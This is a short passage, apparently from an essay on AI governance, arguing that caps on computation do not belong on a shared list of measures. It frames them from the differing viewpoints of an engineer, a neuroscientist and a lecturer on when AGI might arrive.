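Caps on computation don't belong on the shared list. They could give the engineer more time, but they might not constrain the neuroscientist's kind of AGI at all. From the lecturer's perspective, they would slow research now to protect against something she doesn't expect for decades.
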